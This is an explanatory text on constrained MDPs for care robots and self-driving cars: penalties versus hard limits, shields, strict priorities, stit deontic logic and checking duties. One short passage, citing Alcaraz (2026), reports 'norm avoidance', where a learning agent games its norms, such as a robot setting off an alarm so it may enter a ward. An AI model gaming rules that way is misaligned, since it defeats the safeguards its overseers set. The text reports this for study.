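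If states and actions vary continuously, deterministic policies can do as well as lotteries, according to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024). Roughly speaking, the robot can base its choice on an irrelevant detail, such as the last digits of its exact position, instead of tossing a coin. This gives engineers the deterministic program they want, but it makes the people in the ward no safer than a lottery would.

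Randomness can also protect against errors in a learned policy. In the experiments of *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trained policies on recorded data, random policies were much safer than deterministic ones. The paper tentatively suggests that a deterministic policy is dangerous when the system has underestimated how unsafe its one chosen action is, while a random policy still chooses familiar, safe actions some of the time. This reason to randomise does not apply to a robot with a correct model.

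### Why a penalty cannot replace the limit

Suppose the designers replace the limit with a penalty λ for each collision, on top of the existing −20. The shortcut is then worth 7 − 0.1λ, and the long way is still worth 4.

| Extra penalty λ | Shortcut | Fair coin | Long way | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | Shortcut |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 | All tie |
| 40 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | Long way |

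With a penalty below 30 the robot always takes the shortcut, and above 30 it always goes the long way. At exactly 30 the coin toss is optimal, but so is every other policy, including the shortcut on every trip. So no penalty makes the best policy under the limit the only optimal one. The same problem arises whenever the constrained optimum has to be a lottery, because every ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy at least as good as any lottery. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that a fixed penalty is enough the "scalarization fallacy", but notes an exception for extreme bounds, where one of the rewards dominates. For the care robot, a bound of 0 gives the same policy as any penalty above 30.

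*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that involves no danger. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy tosses a fair coin at every step, which divides the time equally among the three places. Suppose instead that the robot earns 1 for each step at the base and a fixed reward w for each step in either region. If w is below 1, no policy earns more than shuttling between the base and one region. If w is above 1, no policy earns more than staying in one region forever. If w is exactly 1, all policies earn the same.

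They solve this by changing the weights while the robot runs. A region's weight rises when the robot has recently spent too little time there and falls when it has spent too much. They prove that the robot then meets its requirements in the long run with probability one, and comes within a small margin of the best achievable reward. The care robot's collision penalty would rise slightly above 30 after a trip through the ward and fall below 30 after a trip the long way round, so the robot would roughly alternate between the two routes. As with the rota, the limit would hold only on average over many trips.

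Penalties can also be hard to adjust. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that has to avoid lava. When the training method subtracted a lava penalty from the reward, even the smallest weight tested, 0.01, reduced visits to the lava to nearly the minimum, so the designers could not use the weight to choose an intermediate level of risk.

A large penalty can still keep a robot within a limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that any sufficiently large penalty on runs that exceed the allowed cost makes every optimal policy feasible. An infinite penalty has the same effect as forbidding such runs. But a feasible policy may not be the best one. With a penalty of 40, the care robot respects the 5% limit but achieves 1.5 fewer units of utility than with the coin toss.

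### One bound for the whole run or one for each state

Suppose the ward is busy half the time, and the robot can see whether it is busy before choosing a route. When the ward is quiet, the shortcut is worth 10 and has no risk of collision. When it is busy, the shortcut is worth 7 and has a 0.1 risk of collision, as before.

If the bound of 0.05 applies to the whole run, the robot may always take the shortcut, because the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5. The risk on busy days is then 0.1, twice the bound, which is allowed because quiet days add no risk. If the bound has to hold in each state, the robot must toss a coin whenever the ward is busy, and its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 7.75. Protecting people in a busy ward to the same standard as everyone else therefore lowers expected utility by 0.75.

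This also breaks the principle behind the Bellman equation, that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the robot has reached. A robot that finds the ward busy and applies the 0.05 bound afresh will reject the policy that was best at the start. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reported that bounds on expected frequencies can have this effect, but limits on each individual run do not. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2012) restores a form of the principle by changing the bound at later states. In the example, the bound would become 0.1 if the ward is busy and 0 if it is quiet. However, a patient in the busy ward might well object to the robot taking more risk today because the ward is quiet on other days.

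A limit can also change decisions that carry no risk themselves, such as the earlier choice between charging and answering a patient's call. Without a limit, the robot should charge and then take the shortcut, for a total of 7. If the limit allows no risk of collision, the robot would have to take the long way after charging, for a total of 4, so it should answer the call instead and get 5.

| Limit on collisions | Best plan | Expected utility |
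|---|---|---|
| None | Charge, then take the shortcut | 7 |
| 0.05 over the whole run | Toss a coin at the start: answer the call, or charge and take the shortcut | 6 |
| 0.05 in every state | Charge, then toss a coin between the routes | 5.5 |
| 0.05, with no coin tosses | Answer the call | 5 |
| No risk | Answer the call | 5 |

When the limit applies to the whole run, the robot tosses the coin at its first decision instead of a later one, because answering the call is a better safe alternative than taking the long way. If it ignored the limit when choosing its first action, it would always charge.

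### Shields

A shield checks each action a robot is about to take and blocks unsafe ones. Engineers can add a shield to a planner they do not fully understand, such as a learned one, because they only have to get the shield right. But blocking actions one at a time does not always lead to the best safe policy.

If the robot planned without taking the shield into account, it charges because it expects to use the shortcut. The shield then blocks the shortcut and the robot goes the long way, for a total of 4 when it could have had 5. The shield prevents the collision but acts too late to improve the first decision. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) make this objection to "ethical governors", which also judge only the robot's next step. The robot avoids the loss if its planner accounts for which actions the shield will block.

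A shield can rule out the best policy even when the planner takes the shield into account. Suppose the bound of 0.05 applies to the whole run, but the shield blocks any single action with a risk above 0.05. It will block the shortcut whenever the ward is busy. The robot then gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on average, although a policy worth 8.5 would have respected the limit.

The same shield can also be too lenient. If the robot has to go past ten wards, each with a shortcut that carries a risk of 0.04, every shortcut passes the test. A robot that takes them all collides with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.34. To enforce a bound on the whole run, the shield has to track the risk the robot has already taken as part of the state.

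The risk of an action also depends on what the robot will do next, which can disrupt a learning system. Lee and colleagues describe a robot with a hazard to its left and, further away, a goal to its right. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and the opposite way otherwise, and it may return to the same spot and choose again. Each step reduces the reward by 1, so the robot earns more by going left, where the run ends sooner, even though it ends in the hazard. The probability of reaching the hazard must not exceed 0.85.

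| What the robot does | Probability of reaching the hazard |
|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0.588 |
| Goes left now and right ever after | 0.824 |
| Always goes left | 0.886 |

While the learner's policy is to go right, going left appears to be within the limit, so the learner switches to left. The risk of going left is then 0.886, which is too high, so it switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Lee and colleagues propose an algorithm that builds up the constraints recursively and avoids this oscillation.

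### Strict priorities

Designers can rank safety above utility instead of setting a bound, as with the fire robot that ranked employees above the building. The robot finds the policies with the lowest achievable risk, then chooses the one with the most utility. Designers don't have to justify a bound such as 0.05, and in a finite model there is always a policy to choose.

The disadvantage is that even the smallest difference in risk overrides any difference in utility. If the long route has no risk and a much faster one has a risk of one in a billion, the robot must take the long route, however urgently the patient needs the medicine. When risks are estimated from data, exact ties almost never occur, so utility would hardly ever affect the choice. Designers can avoid this by treating risks within a small margin as equal, but the margin is then another kind of bound on risk. A margin of 0.01,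 for example, allows any policy whose risk is at most 0.01 above the lowest achievable.

Putting compliance first does not guarantee that a learning agent will comply in the intended way. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies agents supervised by software advisors that represent different stakeholders, and identifies a problem called norm avoidance, where an agent games the norms. Many norms have exceptions, and an agent may learn to create the conditions for an exception. For instance, a robot that may enter a ward only during an alarm could learn to set off the alarm.

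### A planner for self-driving cars

Svegliato and colleagues tested an early planner that keeps the task and the moral limits separate. It maximises the value of the task with the linear program above, and adds constraints that stand for a moral theory:

- For divine command theory, the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state.
- For a theory of duties, the expected total penalty for neglected duties must stay within a tolerance.
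- For virtue ethics, the policy may use only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state.

They admit these are simplified versions of the theories. In their simulations, a car drives through a city whose streets have light pedestrian traffic 80% of the time and heavy traffic otherwise. They measure the "price of morality", which is the largest loss of value in any state compared with the best policy without moral limits. The table gives the range over three trips.

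| Limit | Price of morality |
|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 15–20% |
| Also slow down in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21–28% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16–24% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 7–19% |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21–28% |
| Also copy drivers who avoid highways and crowded places | 30–94% |

The car loses exactly as much performance on each trip by copying cautious drivers as by avoiding the second set of forbidden states, because both require nearly the same driving. The loss under a moral theory therefore depends mostly on the details that the designers put into it. Under the duties with a tolerance of 9, when there are few pedestrians, the car chooses between normal and high speed on its first road with fixed probabilities, so a random choice again determines the risk to people.

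Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to implement a set of requirements both as duties and by changing the rewards. The car could commit minor speeding violations at most once per trip on average, and could never drive fast in heavy pedestrian traffic. When the experts wrote duties, all their policies were optimal and met the requirements. When they changed the rewards, most of the policies were too aggressive or too cautious. Writing the duties took 24 minutes on average, and changing the rewards took 45. With only seven participants, this is weak evidence about how easy the methods are to use. The task may also have been impossible using rewards alone, because the best policy under a limit on an average often chooses between actions at random, and no reward makes such a policy the only optimal one.

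### Strict priorities in trolley problems

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, test learning agents on 98 variants of the trolley problem. The agent moves around a grid, where it can pull levers and push people, and earns its ordinary reward for reaching a goal. A separate "morality chain" ranks the norms that apply. Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1, and the overall score is a weighted average, with weights that approximate a strict order:

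wₖ = 1, and wᵢ₋₁ = (wᵢ + … + wₖ + 1) / β

The lowest of the k norms has weight 1, and β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should matter. With β = 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and three have weights of 20200, 200 and 1.

In one scenario, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards three others, or push one person into its path. The formula gives these options the following scores.

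| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When avoiding personal harm is the top-ranked norm, saving two lives by diverting the trolley raises the score by only 0.002. An action may therefore score close to 1 despite seriously failing a lower-ranked norm.

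Rosen and colleagues report results for 14 combinations of scenario and chain. They compare a random policy with four learners, one of which is trained only on the task's reward.

| Learner | How it treats moral costs | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| PPO Shaped | Subtracts a fixed multiple from the reward | 0.79–1.00 |
| CPO | Keeps them below a threshold | 0.47–0.91 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Keeps them below a threshold by adjusting a penalty | 0.02–0.76 |
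| PPO | Ignores them | 0.02–0.52 |
| Random policy | Ignores them | 0.05–0.96 |

The fixed penalty had the highest score in all 14 cases, while PPO-Lagrangian did worse than the random policy in 13. This is consistent with the limits of penalties described above and is not necessarily evidence against constraints, because the best policy in these dilemmas is usually to keep the most important harm as low as possible, which is the extreme case where a penalty works. A penalty would do worse if the best policy were a compromise at an intermediate level of risk. The results also reflect how well each algorithm learns, since a method that fails to find a good feasible policy will score badly even if one exists.

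The training signal penalises an agent only once per run for breaking a norm about actions, so after the agent has pushed one person, the norm against pushing no longer deters it from pushing another. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that a strict order cannot represent a tragic dilemma between norms of equal force.

### When no policy is feasible

Suppose the long way is closed, the robot has to deliver the medicine, and the risk of collision must still be no more than 0.05. The shortcut has a risk of 0.1, so no policy meets both requirements, and a solver will report that the linear program has no solution. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and advise its developers to reconsider the model or the moral limits.

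Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, argue that it can be an advantage for a system to be unrealizable. They compare two limits on a car merging into a single lane. An act-utilitarian limit allows only actions whose total value for the other drivers is within some tolerance of the highest available. At least one action always qualifies, so a feasible policy exists however bad the options are. A limit based on the Golden Rule forbids any action that lowers another driver's expected value by more than the tolerance. In a version of the problem with an added risk of accidents, no policy meets this limit if the tolerance is below 0.5. Engineers then have to ask whether the car should be there at all.

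That advice is useful at the design stage, but a robot already on its way still has to act. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, it chooses the best safe action or, if none is safe, the least unsafe one. This creates a sharp break at the bound. With a bound of 0.05, a robot whose lowest achievable risk is 0.049 may accept a slightly higher risk, up to the bound, to gain utility, but if its lowest achievable risk is 0.051, it must minimise risk regardless of utility.

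When norms conflict, one can give each a weight and minimise the total weight of the violations. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right. Another, with weight 2, forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there.

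| Situation | Violations if the car moves right | Violations if it stays |
|---|---|---|
| No cyclist | 0 | 1 |
| A cyclist | 2 | 1 |
| The car cannot tell (worst case) | 2 | 1 |

If the car cannot tell whether a cyclist is there, Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case, so it stays where it is. They reject a plain average because the possibilities may not be equally likely. But if the car has an estimate q of the probability of a cyclist, it can use q to weight the possibilities. Moving right has an expected violation of 2q, which is less than the violation of 1 for staying whenever q is below 0.5. At q = 0.01, the worst-case rule would keep the car in the emergency vehicle's way because of a 1% chance that a cyclist is there. A designer who thinks a threshold of 0.5 is much too high can give the cyclist's norm more weight. With a weight of 1,000, the car should move right only if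 q is below 0.001.

Weights bring back the trade-offs that hard limits were supposed to exclude, since enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one. Sileno and Zurek suggest rules for which norm gives way in a particular situation. For example, a norm might give way only when the gain in value or the harm avoided exceeds a threshold. A hospital could let the care robot exceed the 5% limit if the patient would otherwise die, and require it to wait for a nurse in every other case. The limit stays strict for ordinary deliveries, and the staff decide in advance which emergencies justify the extra risk.

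## Can a machine's duties be derived from its utilities and checked?

So far, designers have written safety limits separately from the utility function. One can also start from the utility function, define a machine's duties as whatever it guarantees by acting optimally, and check whether these include the duties its designers want. This requires a logic that can express both what an agent brings about and what it ought to bring about.

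In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) distinguish four statements about a self-driving car. It *will* change lanes, perhaps because it hits a slippery patch. It *can* change lanes, but may not. It *sees to it that* it changes lanes, meaning that its own action ensures the change. It *ought to* change lanes, which may be true even if it never does. The temporal logics engineers normally use for verification cannot express the last statement. "Obligatory" cannot be treated as "necessary", because then every obligatory thing would happen and no agent could ever break a duty.

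### Choices as sets of histories

Stit logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that", represents time as a tree. A moment is a point in the tree where an agent may have a choice. A history is a single branch of the tree, representing one complete course of events. A choice is the set of histories that are still possible once the agent has made it.

At the start, the care robot has three possible histories: it delivers on time through the ward, hits someone in the ward, or delivers late by the long way. The shortcut is the set of the first two histories, and the long way is the set containing only the third.

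An agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history its choice allows. If the robot goes the long way, it sees to it that there is no collision. If it takes the shortcut, it does not see to it that the medicine arrives on time, even if the medicine does arrive on time, because the same choice could have led to a collision. It does see to it that the probability of the medicine arriving on time is at least 0.9. A stricter version of the operator also requires that A be false in some history that was possible at that moment, which excludes inevitable events such as the sun rising.

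### Horty's definition of "ought"

The philosopher John Horty added utilities to this logic in a 2001 book. Every history has a value. One choice dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, each of its histories is at least as good as each history of the other choice, and the reverse is not true. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. Horty's definition of duty is then:

an agent ought to see to it that A if and only if A is true in every history of every optimal choice

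In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues give a small example in which an agent has two choices. The first leads to a value of 0 or 2, and the second to 0 or −1. The first dominates because its worst result is as good as the second's best. A proposition q is true in both histories of the first choice, so the agent ought to see to it that q.

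Dominance often fails to rank the choices. The care robot's shortcut has a utility of 10 or −20 and the long way has a utility of 4, so neither dominates and both are optimal. The robot then has a duty to ensure only what both routes guarantee, which does not include avoiding a collision or arriving on time. Similarly, when two robots must meet to lift a patient, each does better at whichever site the other chooses, A or B, so neither has a duty to go to either site.

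For machines that maximise expected utility, the lack of probabilities in Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* is a more serious limitation than its emphasis on utilitarianism, which a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* suggests is the book's main limitation.

### Expected utility in place of dominance

In *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced dominance with expected utility and called the result expected act utilitarianism. Under it, an agent ought to see to it that A if every choice with the highest expected value guarantees A. In their example, the agent first chooses between K₁ and K₂, and if it chooses K₁, it must then choose between K₃ and K₄.

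| Choices | What can happen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| K₂ | B is true, with value 10 (probability 0.5) or 5 (0.5) | 7.5 |
| K₁, then K₃ | A is true, with value 7 | 7 |
| K₁, then K₄ | B is true, with value 8 (0.7) or 4 (0.3) | 6.8 |

K₁ has a value of 7, because the agent can follow it with K₃. K₂ has a value of 7.5, so it is the only optimal first choice. B is true in both of K₂'s histories, so the agent ought to see to it that B. The agent would have no such duty under Horty's definition, because neither action dominates the other and K₁ does not guarantee B. K₁ can lead to 7, which is better than K₂'s worst result of 5, and K₂ can lead to 10, which is better than any result of K₁.

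Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that, under this "ought", an agent can ensure whatever it ought to ensure. They also prove that its duties never conflict, because an optimal choice contains at least one history and no history makes both A and not-A true. The logic therefore cannot represent a genuine dilemma, such as the one that left the fire robot with no permissible plan.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also point out that the logic is not committed to any ethical theory, and that "utilitarian" refers only to its use of numerical values. The resulting duties can sound odd. Without a safety limit, the care robot's best policy is the shortcut, which leads to a collision with probability 0.1, so the robot ought to see to it that a collision happens with probability *at least* 0.1. This "ought" describes only what follows from the utility function, and designers still have to judge whether that is acceptable.

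### From an MDP to a tree

An MDP becomes a stit model when one unrolls it from its starting state:

1. Each visit to a state becomes a separate moment, so a state that the robot visits three times gives three moments.
2. Each run of the MDP becomes a history, whose value is the discounted sum of the rewards along it.
3. Each action becomes the set of histories that are still possible after it, and the transition probabilities stay the same.

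The value of an action K at moment m is then:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · [ R(m′) + γ · max Q(K′) ]

The sum is over the moments m′ that may follow, the maximum is over the choices K′ available at m′, and γ is the discount factor. This is the Bellman equation with moments in place of states, so an action is optimal in the tree exactly when it is optimal in the MDP. If the MDP has loops, the tree is infinite, but a computer can do the calculations on the MDP without building the tree.

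### Duties at a moment and duties of a strategy

If A is worth 10 instead of 7 in the example above, K₁ becomes the best first choice, with a value of 10. Yet the agent has no duty at the first moment to see to it that A, because after K₁ it could still choose K₄, which does not lead to A. The value of K₁ is calculated on the assumption that the agent will choose well later, but a duty at one moment covers only what the agent's later choices cannot undo.

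*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) therefore adds strategic duties. An agent has a strategic duty to ensure A if, whichever optimal strategy it follows from now on, A is true in every history that can occur. The best strategy here is K₁ followed by K₃, which guarantees A, so the agent has a strategic duty to ensure A.

The robot choosing between charging and answering a call shows the same difference. Its duty at the first moment is to charge. Its strategic duty is to charge and then deliver the medicine on time with probability at least 0.9, which depends on taking the shortcut later. Because this logic values each action by its best continuation, it gives the possibilist answer about Professor Procrastinate.

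### Checking a duty

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check a strategic duty in three steps:

1. Find an optimal policy of the MDP by solving the Bellman equation.
2. Delete every action that this policy does not use, which leaves a Markov chain.
3. Use the model checker Storm to test whether the chain satisfies the duty's PCTL formula.

If it does, the agent has the duty. To check a duty at a single moment, one fixes only the first action and leaves all later choices open.

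The algorithm assumes that there is only one optimal policy and picks one if several tie, which can give a wrong answer. With an extra collision penalty of exactly 30, the care robot's two routes are equally good. If the algorithm picked the long way, it would report a duty to avoid collisions, although the shortcut is also optimal. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that one could require all the optimal policies to pass. With discounted rewards, this could be done by keeping every optimal action in step 2 and checking the formula under all the remaining policies, which model checkers can already do.

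They tested the method on a model of the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The model had 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and over 3 million transitions. They wrote 20 formulas, such as "the cart reaches the first fifth of the track with probability at least 0.7", and published times for seven of them. Checking whether the agent had a duty to satisfy a formula took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary computer. Checking whether *any* strategy would satisfy it took 47 to 63 seconds, probably because this check considers all the actions, while the first has fewer than 200,000 transitions left after step 2. The model was an approximation built from recorded runs of a random policy, so the results apply to the real cart only to the extent that the model is accurate.

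A checker can test only the duties that someone thinks of. In an example from the 2022 paper, a designer confirms that a nurse robot has a duty to help a patient, but does not suspect that it also has a duty to speed away afterwards with probability at least 0.4. Listing every duty is impractical because even short formulas can number over 100,000, and most are trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead built a tool that proposes valid duties, asks the designer to score them from 0 to 100, and learns which kinds are interesting. In a pilot study with four graduate students, its final suggestions scored 66 on average, compared with 13 for random duties.

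The same algorithm can also check what an agent ought to do after a duty has been broken. For example, if a robot ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and the cabinet is not full, it ought to order more medicine. To check such a duty, one runs the algorithm from a state where the first duty has been broken.

### The windy drone

If the best policy for the mission lacks a duty that the designers want, they have to change the policy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas study a drone that carries hazardous biological material across a small grid to a hospital. It gets 10 points at each step in the hospital and loses 1 at each step elsewhere. Because of the wind, it moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips in another direction. The fastest route passes over a playground, which the drone must avoid with probability at least 0.75. In the best case, the detour is almost twice as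 long as the fastest route.

They tried three ways of finding a good policy that meets this requirement. Two use gradients, which measure how much a small change in each action's probability would raise a given quantity.

| Method | How it works | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Maximise utility alone | near 0 | 142 |
| Line search | Try 100 steps between the safest policy and the best one for the mission | near 1 | about 110 |
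| Average gradient | Follow the average of the gradients for utility and safety | near 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating gradient | Follow the safety gradient below the threshold and the utility gradient above it | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

The line search started from the safest policy and found nothing better. As it moved towards the fastest policy, utility fell and did not begin to recover until about the fortieth step. The probability of avoiding the playground dropped below 0.75 at about the fiftieth step. Utility probably fell because the intermediate policies choose between two routes afresh at every move, so the drone wastes time going back and forth.

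A much simpler method does almost as well as the best of the three. Before take-off, the drone could choose the fastest policy with probability 0.25 or the safest with probability 0.75, and then keep to its choice. It would avoid the playground with a probability of about 0.75 and have an expected utility of about 0.25 × 142 + 0.75 × 110 = 118. The gradient search therefore gains little over this lottery, although the people at the playground could object to the lottery for the same reasons as the people in the ward.

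The result of the alternating search also depends on its settings. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found utilities from 107 to 119 among the settings that met the requirement. When the search changed only one action probability at a time, it failed and left the drone with a 0.01 chance of avoiding the playground. No method showed how close its result was to the best possible one.

In a further test, agents had to learn the rewards by exploring 24 random grids while a shield blocked actions that would break their duty. Agents that learned from utility alone did not learn to avoid the forbidden squares themselves, and without the shield they would have met their duty with an average probability below 0.2. Agents that also followed the safety gradient did much better, although their average probability levelled off slightly below the required 0.75.

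### Improving a policy one action at a time

Makarova and Abbas instead use policy improvement. The ordinary version starts with any policy and keeps switching single actions to better ones. In a finite MDP with discounted rewards and no constraint, it always ends at a globally optimal policy. Their version also requires that some event, such as reaching a goal without first entering a hazard, happen with probability at least λ.

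1. Start with a policy that meets the requirement, which one can find by maximising the probability of the event.
2. Calculate the value of each state and the probability x(s) of the event from each state s under the current policy.
3. For each action a in state s, calculate the probability of the event if the robot takes a once and then follows the current policy: Y(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′).
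4. Keep only the actions for which Y(s, a) is at least λ. If the event is impossible from s, keep them all.
5. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected utility if it is better than the current one.
6. Go through the states in turn until a full pass changes nothing.

The paper's theorem is that this procedure ends with a feasible policy that is a local optimum, meaning no single allowed change of action improves it. According to the proof, every switch keeps the policy feasible and raises its utility, so no policy can occur twice. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the procedure must stop, and it stops only when no allowed switch improves the policy.

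The first part of this argument is wrong. Suppose λ is 0.4, and the robot reaches state s from the start with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. At s, its current action succeeds with probability 1, so it succeeds from the start with probability 0.5, which meets the requirement. Another action at s has higher utility but succeeds with probability 0.4. The algorithm allows the switch because 0.4 meets the bound at s, but the robot then succeeds from the start with probability only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, half the required probability. The paper's appendices do not add a check on the probability of success from the start that would prevent this.

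The test at each state can also be too strict. Suppose instead that the robot always succeeds when it does not pass through s. If an action at s succeeds with probability 0.3, the probability of success from the start is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. This is above 0.4, but the algorithm would still reject the action.

Both errors can be fixed by recalculating the probability from the start for each proposed switch and rejecting the switch only if that probability is below λ. The proof then works. Otherwise, one has to check the final policy separately, as Makarova and Abbas did in their experiments.

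### Results on two small models

They compared the algorithm's results with the best policies in their four-state model and in their six-state model, a robot on a grid.

| Model | Requirement | Best feasible utility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | Reach s₃ with probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | Global optimum |
| Four states | Reach s₂ before s₃ with probability at least 0.56 | 69.98 | Global optimum |
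| Grid | Reach s₂ with probability at least 0.3 | 78.71 | Local optimum, 26.03 |
| Grid | Reach a goal before a hazard with probability at least 0.85 | 168.42 | Local optimum |

In the third case, the algorithm found a policy worth only a third of the best one. The robot goes east from the start to square s₁. If it goes east again, it always reaches s₂, where it earns 3 per step. If it goes south, it reaches s₂ or s₄ with equal probability, and from s₄ it can go west to a square that earns 20 per step. The best policy goes south from s₁ and west from s₄.

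The initial policy went south from s₁ and east from s₄, so it was one change away from the optimum. The algorithm checked s₁ first and switched it to east, which raised the utility from 14.64 to 26.03. After that, only switching s₁ back to south and s₄ to west together would raise the utility further. Switching s₁ alone would lower it, and switching s₄ alone would not change the utility from the start state, because the robot no longer goes to s₄.

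Ordinary policy improvement would avoid this problem, because it also improves states the robot does not currently visit. It would switch s₄ to west and then find that south was better at s₁. The test in step 4 probably prevents this here, since a robot that goes west from s₄ can no longer reach s₂. If the algorithm applied the test from the start instead, it would allow both switches and reach 78.71.

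Correcting the test does not remove every local optimum, because several choices can share one risk limit. Suppose a robot passes two wards and its total collision risk may not exceed 0.05. The shortcut through the first ward gains 1 unit of utility at a risk of 0.04, and the shortcut through the second gains 3 units at a risk of 0.05. A robot that already takes the first shortcut cannot add the second without exceeding the limit, and it loses utility if it gives up the first, so it stays at a gain of 1 even though taking only the second would gain 3.

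To escape local optima, Makarova and Abbas let the algorithm pick a random permitted action with probability ε, even if that action lowers utility. If ε is too small, the algorithm stays at a local optimum, and if it is too large, the policy keeps changing. For the last requirement in the table, they ran the algorithm 100 times for each of several values of ε. With the best value, 0.4, it reached the global optimum in 42 of the 100 runs. With any positive ε, the algorithm will visit the best policy if it runs forever, but Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this is little more than trying every policy.

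A designer could run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. If each run has a 42% chance of success, ten runs all fail about 0.4% of the time. But the 42 successful runs could be identified only because the model was small enough to try every policy. In a larger model, the designer would need a bound on the optimality gap to know whether any of the ten had succeeded.

### Duties from a utility that nobody has written down

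This method involves two utility functions. The designers write down the first, which represents the robot's mission. The second, which Makarova and Abbas call R_d, is the source of the robot's duties, because in stit logic an agent ought to do whatever maximises utility. On their account, respecting a duty means acting optimally according to R_d, so the robot should find all the policies that maximise R_d and pick the one among them that is best for its mission. But nobody has written R_d down, and the algorithm uses only a formula that the designers write instead.

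Makarova and Abbas recognise this problem. They suspect that no step-by-step reward can express some of these formulas, so R_d might have to assign values to whole histories. Designers would then need a criterion for assigning these values, and the natural way to state it is as a logical formula. But the utility was supposed to explain where the formula came from. Makarova and Abbas conclude that this circularity seems to make the second utility unnecessary, which goes against the basic idea that duties come from utilities.

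For some limits on risk, no suitable R_d exists. Suppose chance sends a robot to ward A or ward B with equal probability. Each has a shortcut with a collision risk of 0.1, and the total risk may be at most 0.05. So the robot may use the shortcut in A only, in B only or in neither. If all three policies maximise R_d, then using either shortcut makes no difference to its expected value. Using both must therefore maximise R_d as well, although the total risk is then 0.1. This is true even if R_d assigns values to whole histories. Penalising collisions instead would rule out every shortcut, as a large penalty did for the care robot.

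One can avoid the circle by starting with duties. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) presents a stit logic that does not define duties by utilities, then shows how to turn its models into utilitarian ones in which the same statements are true. The construction uses Horty's dominance instead of expected utility, so it does not produce the missing R_d for the two wards. But it does show that a set of duties can have a utilitarian representation even if nobody derived them from the good they do.

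## How can one prove that no better safe policy exists?

A proof that a policy is the best safe one has to rule out every alternative. Makarova and Abbas did this by trying them all, which is possible only in very small models.

In larger models, a proof of optimality usually compares two bounds on the best achievable value. The value of the policy at hand is a lower bound. An upper bound, a number that no feasible policy can exceed, is harder to find. The optimality gap is at most the difference between the two bounds, so if they are equal, the policy is a global optimum.

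### An upper bound for every policy

Suppose a function U assigns a number to every state, with 0 for final states, and satisfies the Bellman inequality for every state s and every action a:

U(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s′) + U(s′) ]

If the model is finite and the task is sure to end, no policy has a value above U(s₀). The proof uses the sum of the utility collected so far and U for the robot's current state. By the inequality, no action can raise the expected value of this sum. The sum is U(s₀) at the start and equals the collected utility at the end, so the expected utility is at most U(s₀). This also holds for policies that use memory or random choices.

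Consider again the robot that can either charge first or answer a patient's call.

| State | U | What the inequality requires |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | At least 0 + 8 (charge) and 3 + 4 (answer the call) |
| Charged | 8 | At least 7 (shortcut) and 4 (long way) |
| After the call | 4 | At least 2 (late delivery) |

All five comparisons hold, so no policy is worth more than 8. A robot that answers the call gets 5, so it is at most 3 units short of the optimum, and the true gap is 2. Lowering U to 7, 7 and 2 still satisfies the inequality and gives an upper bound of 7, which proves that charging and then taking the shortcut is optimal.

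U is a certificate because anyone can check the comparisons, however U was found. A designer could guess it or take it from an unreliable program.

### Putting a price on risk

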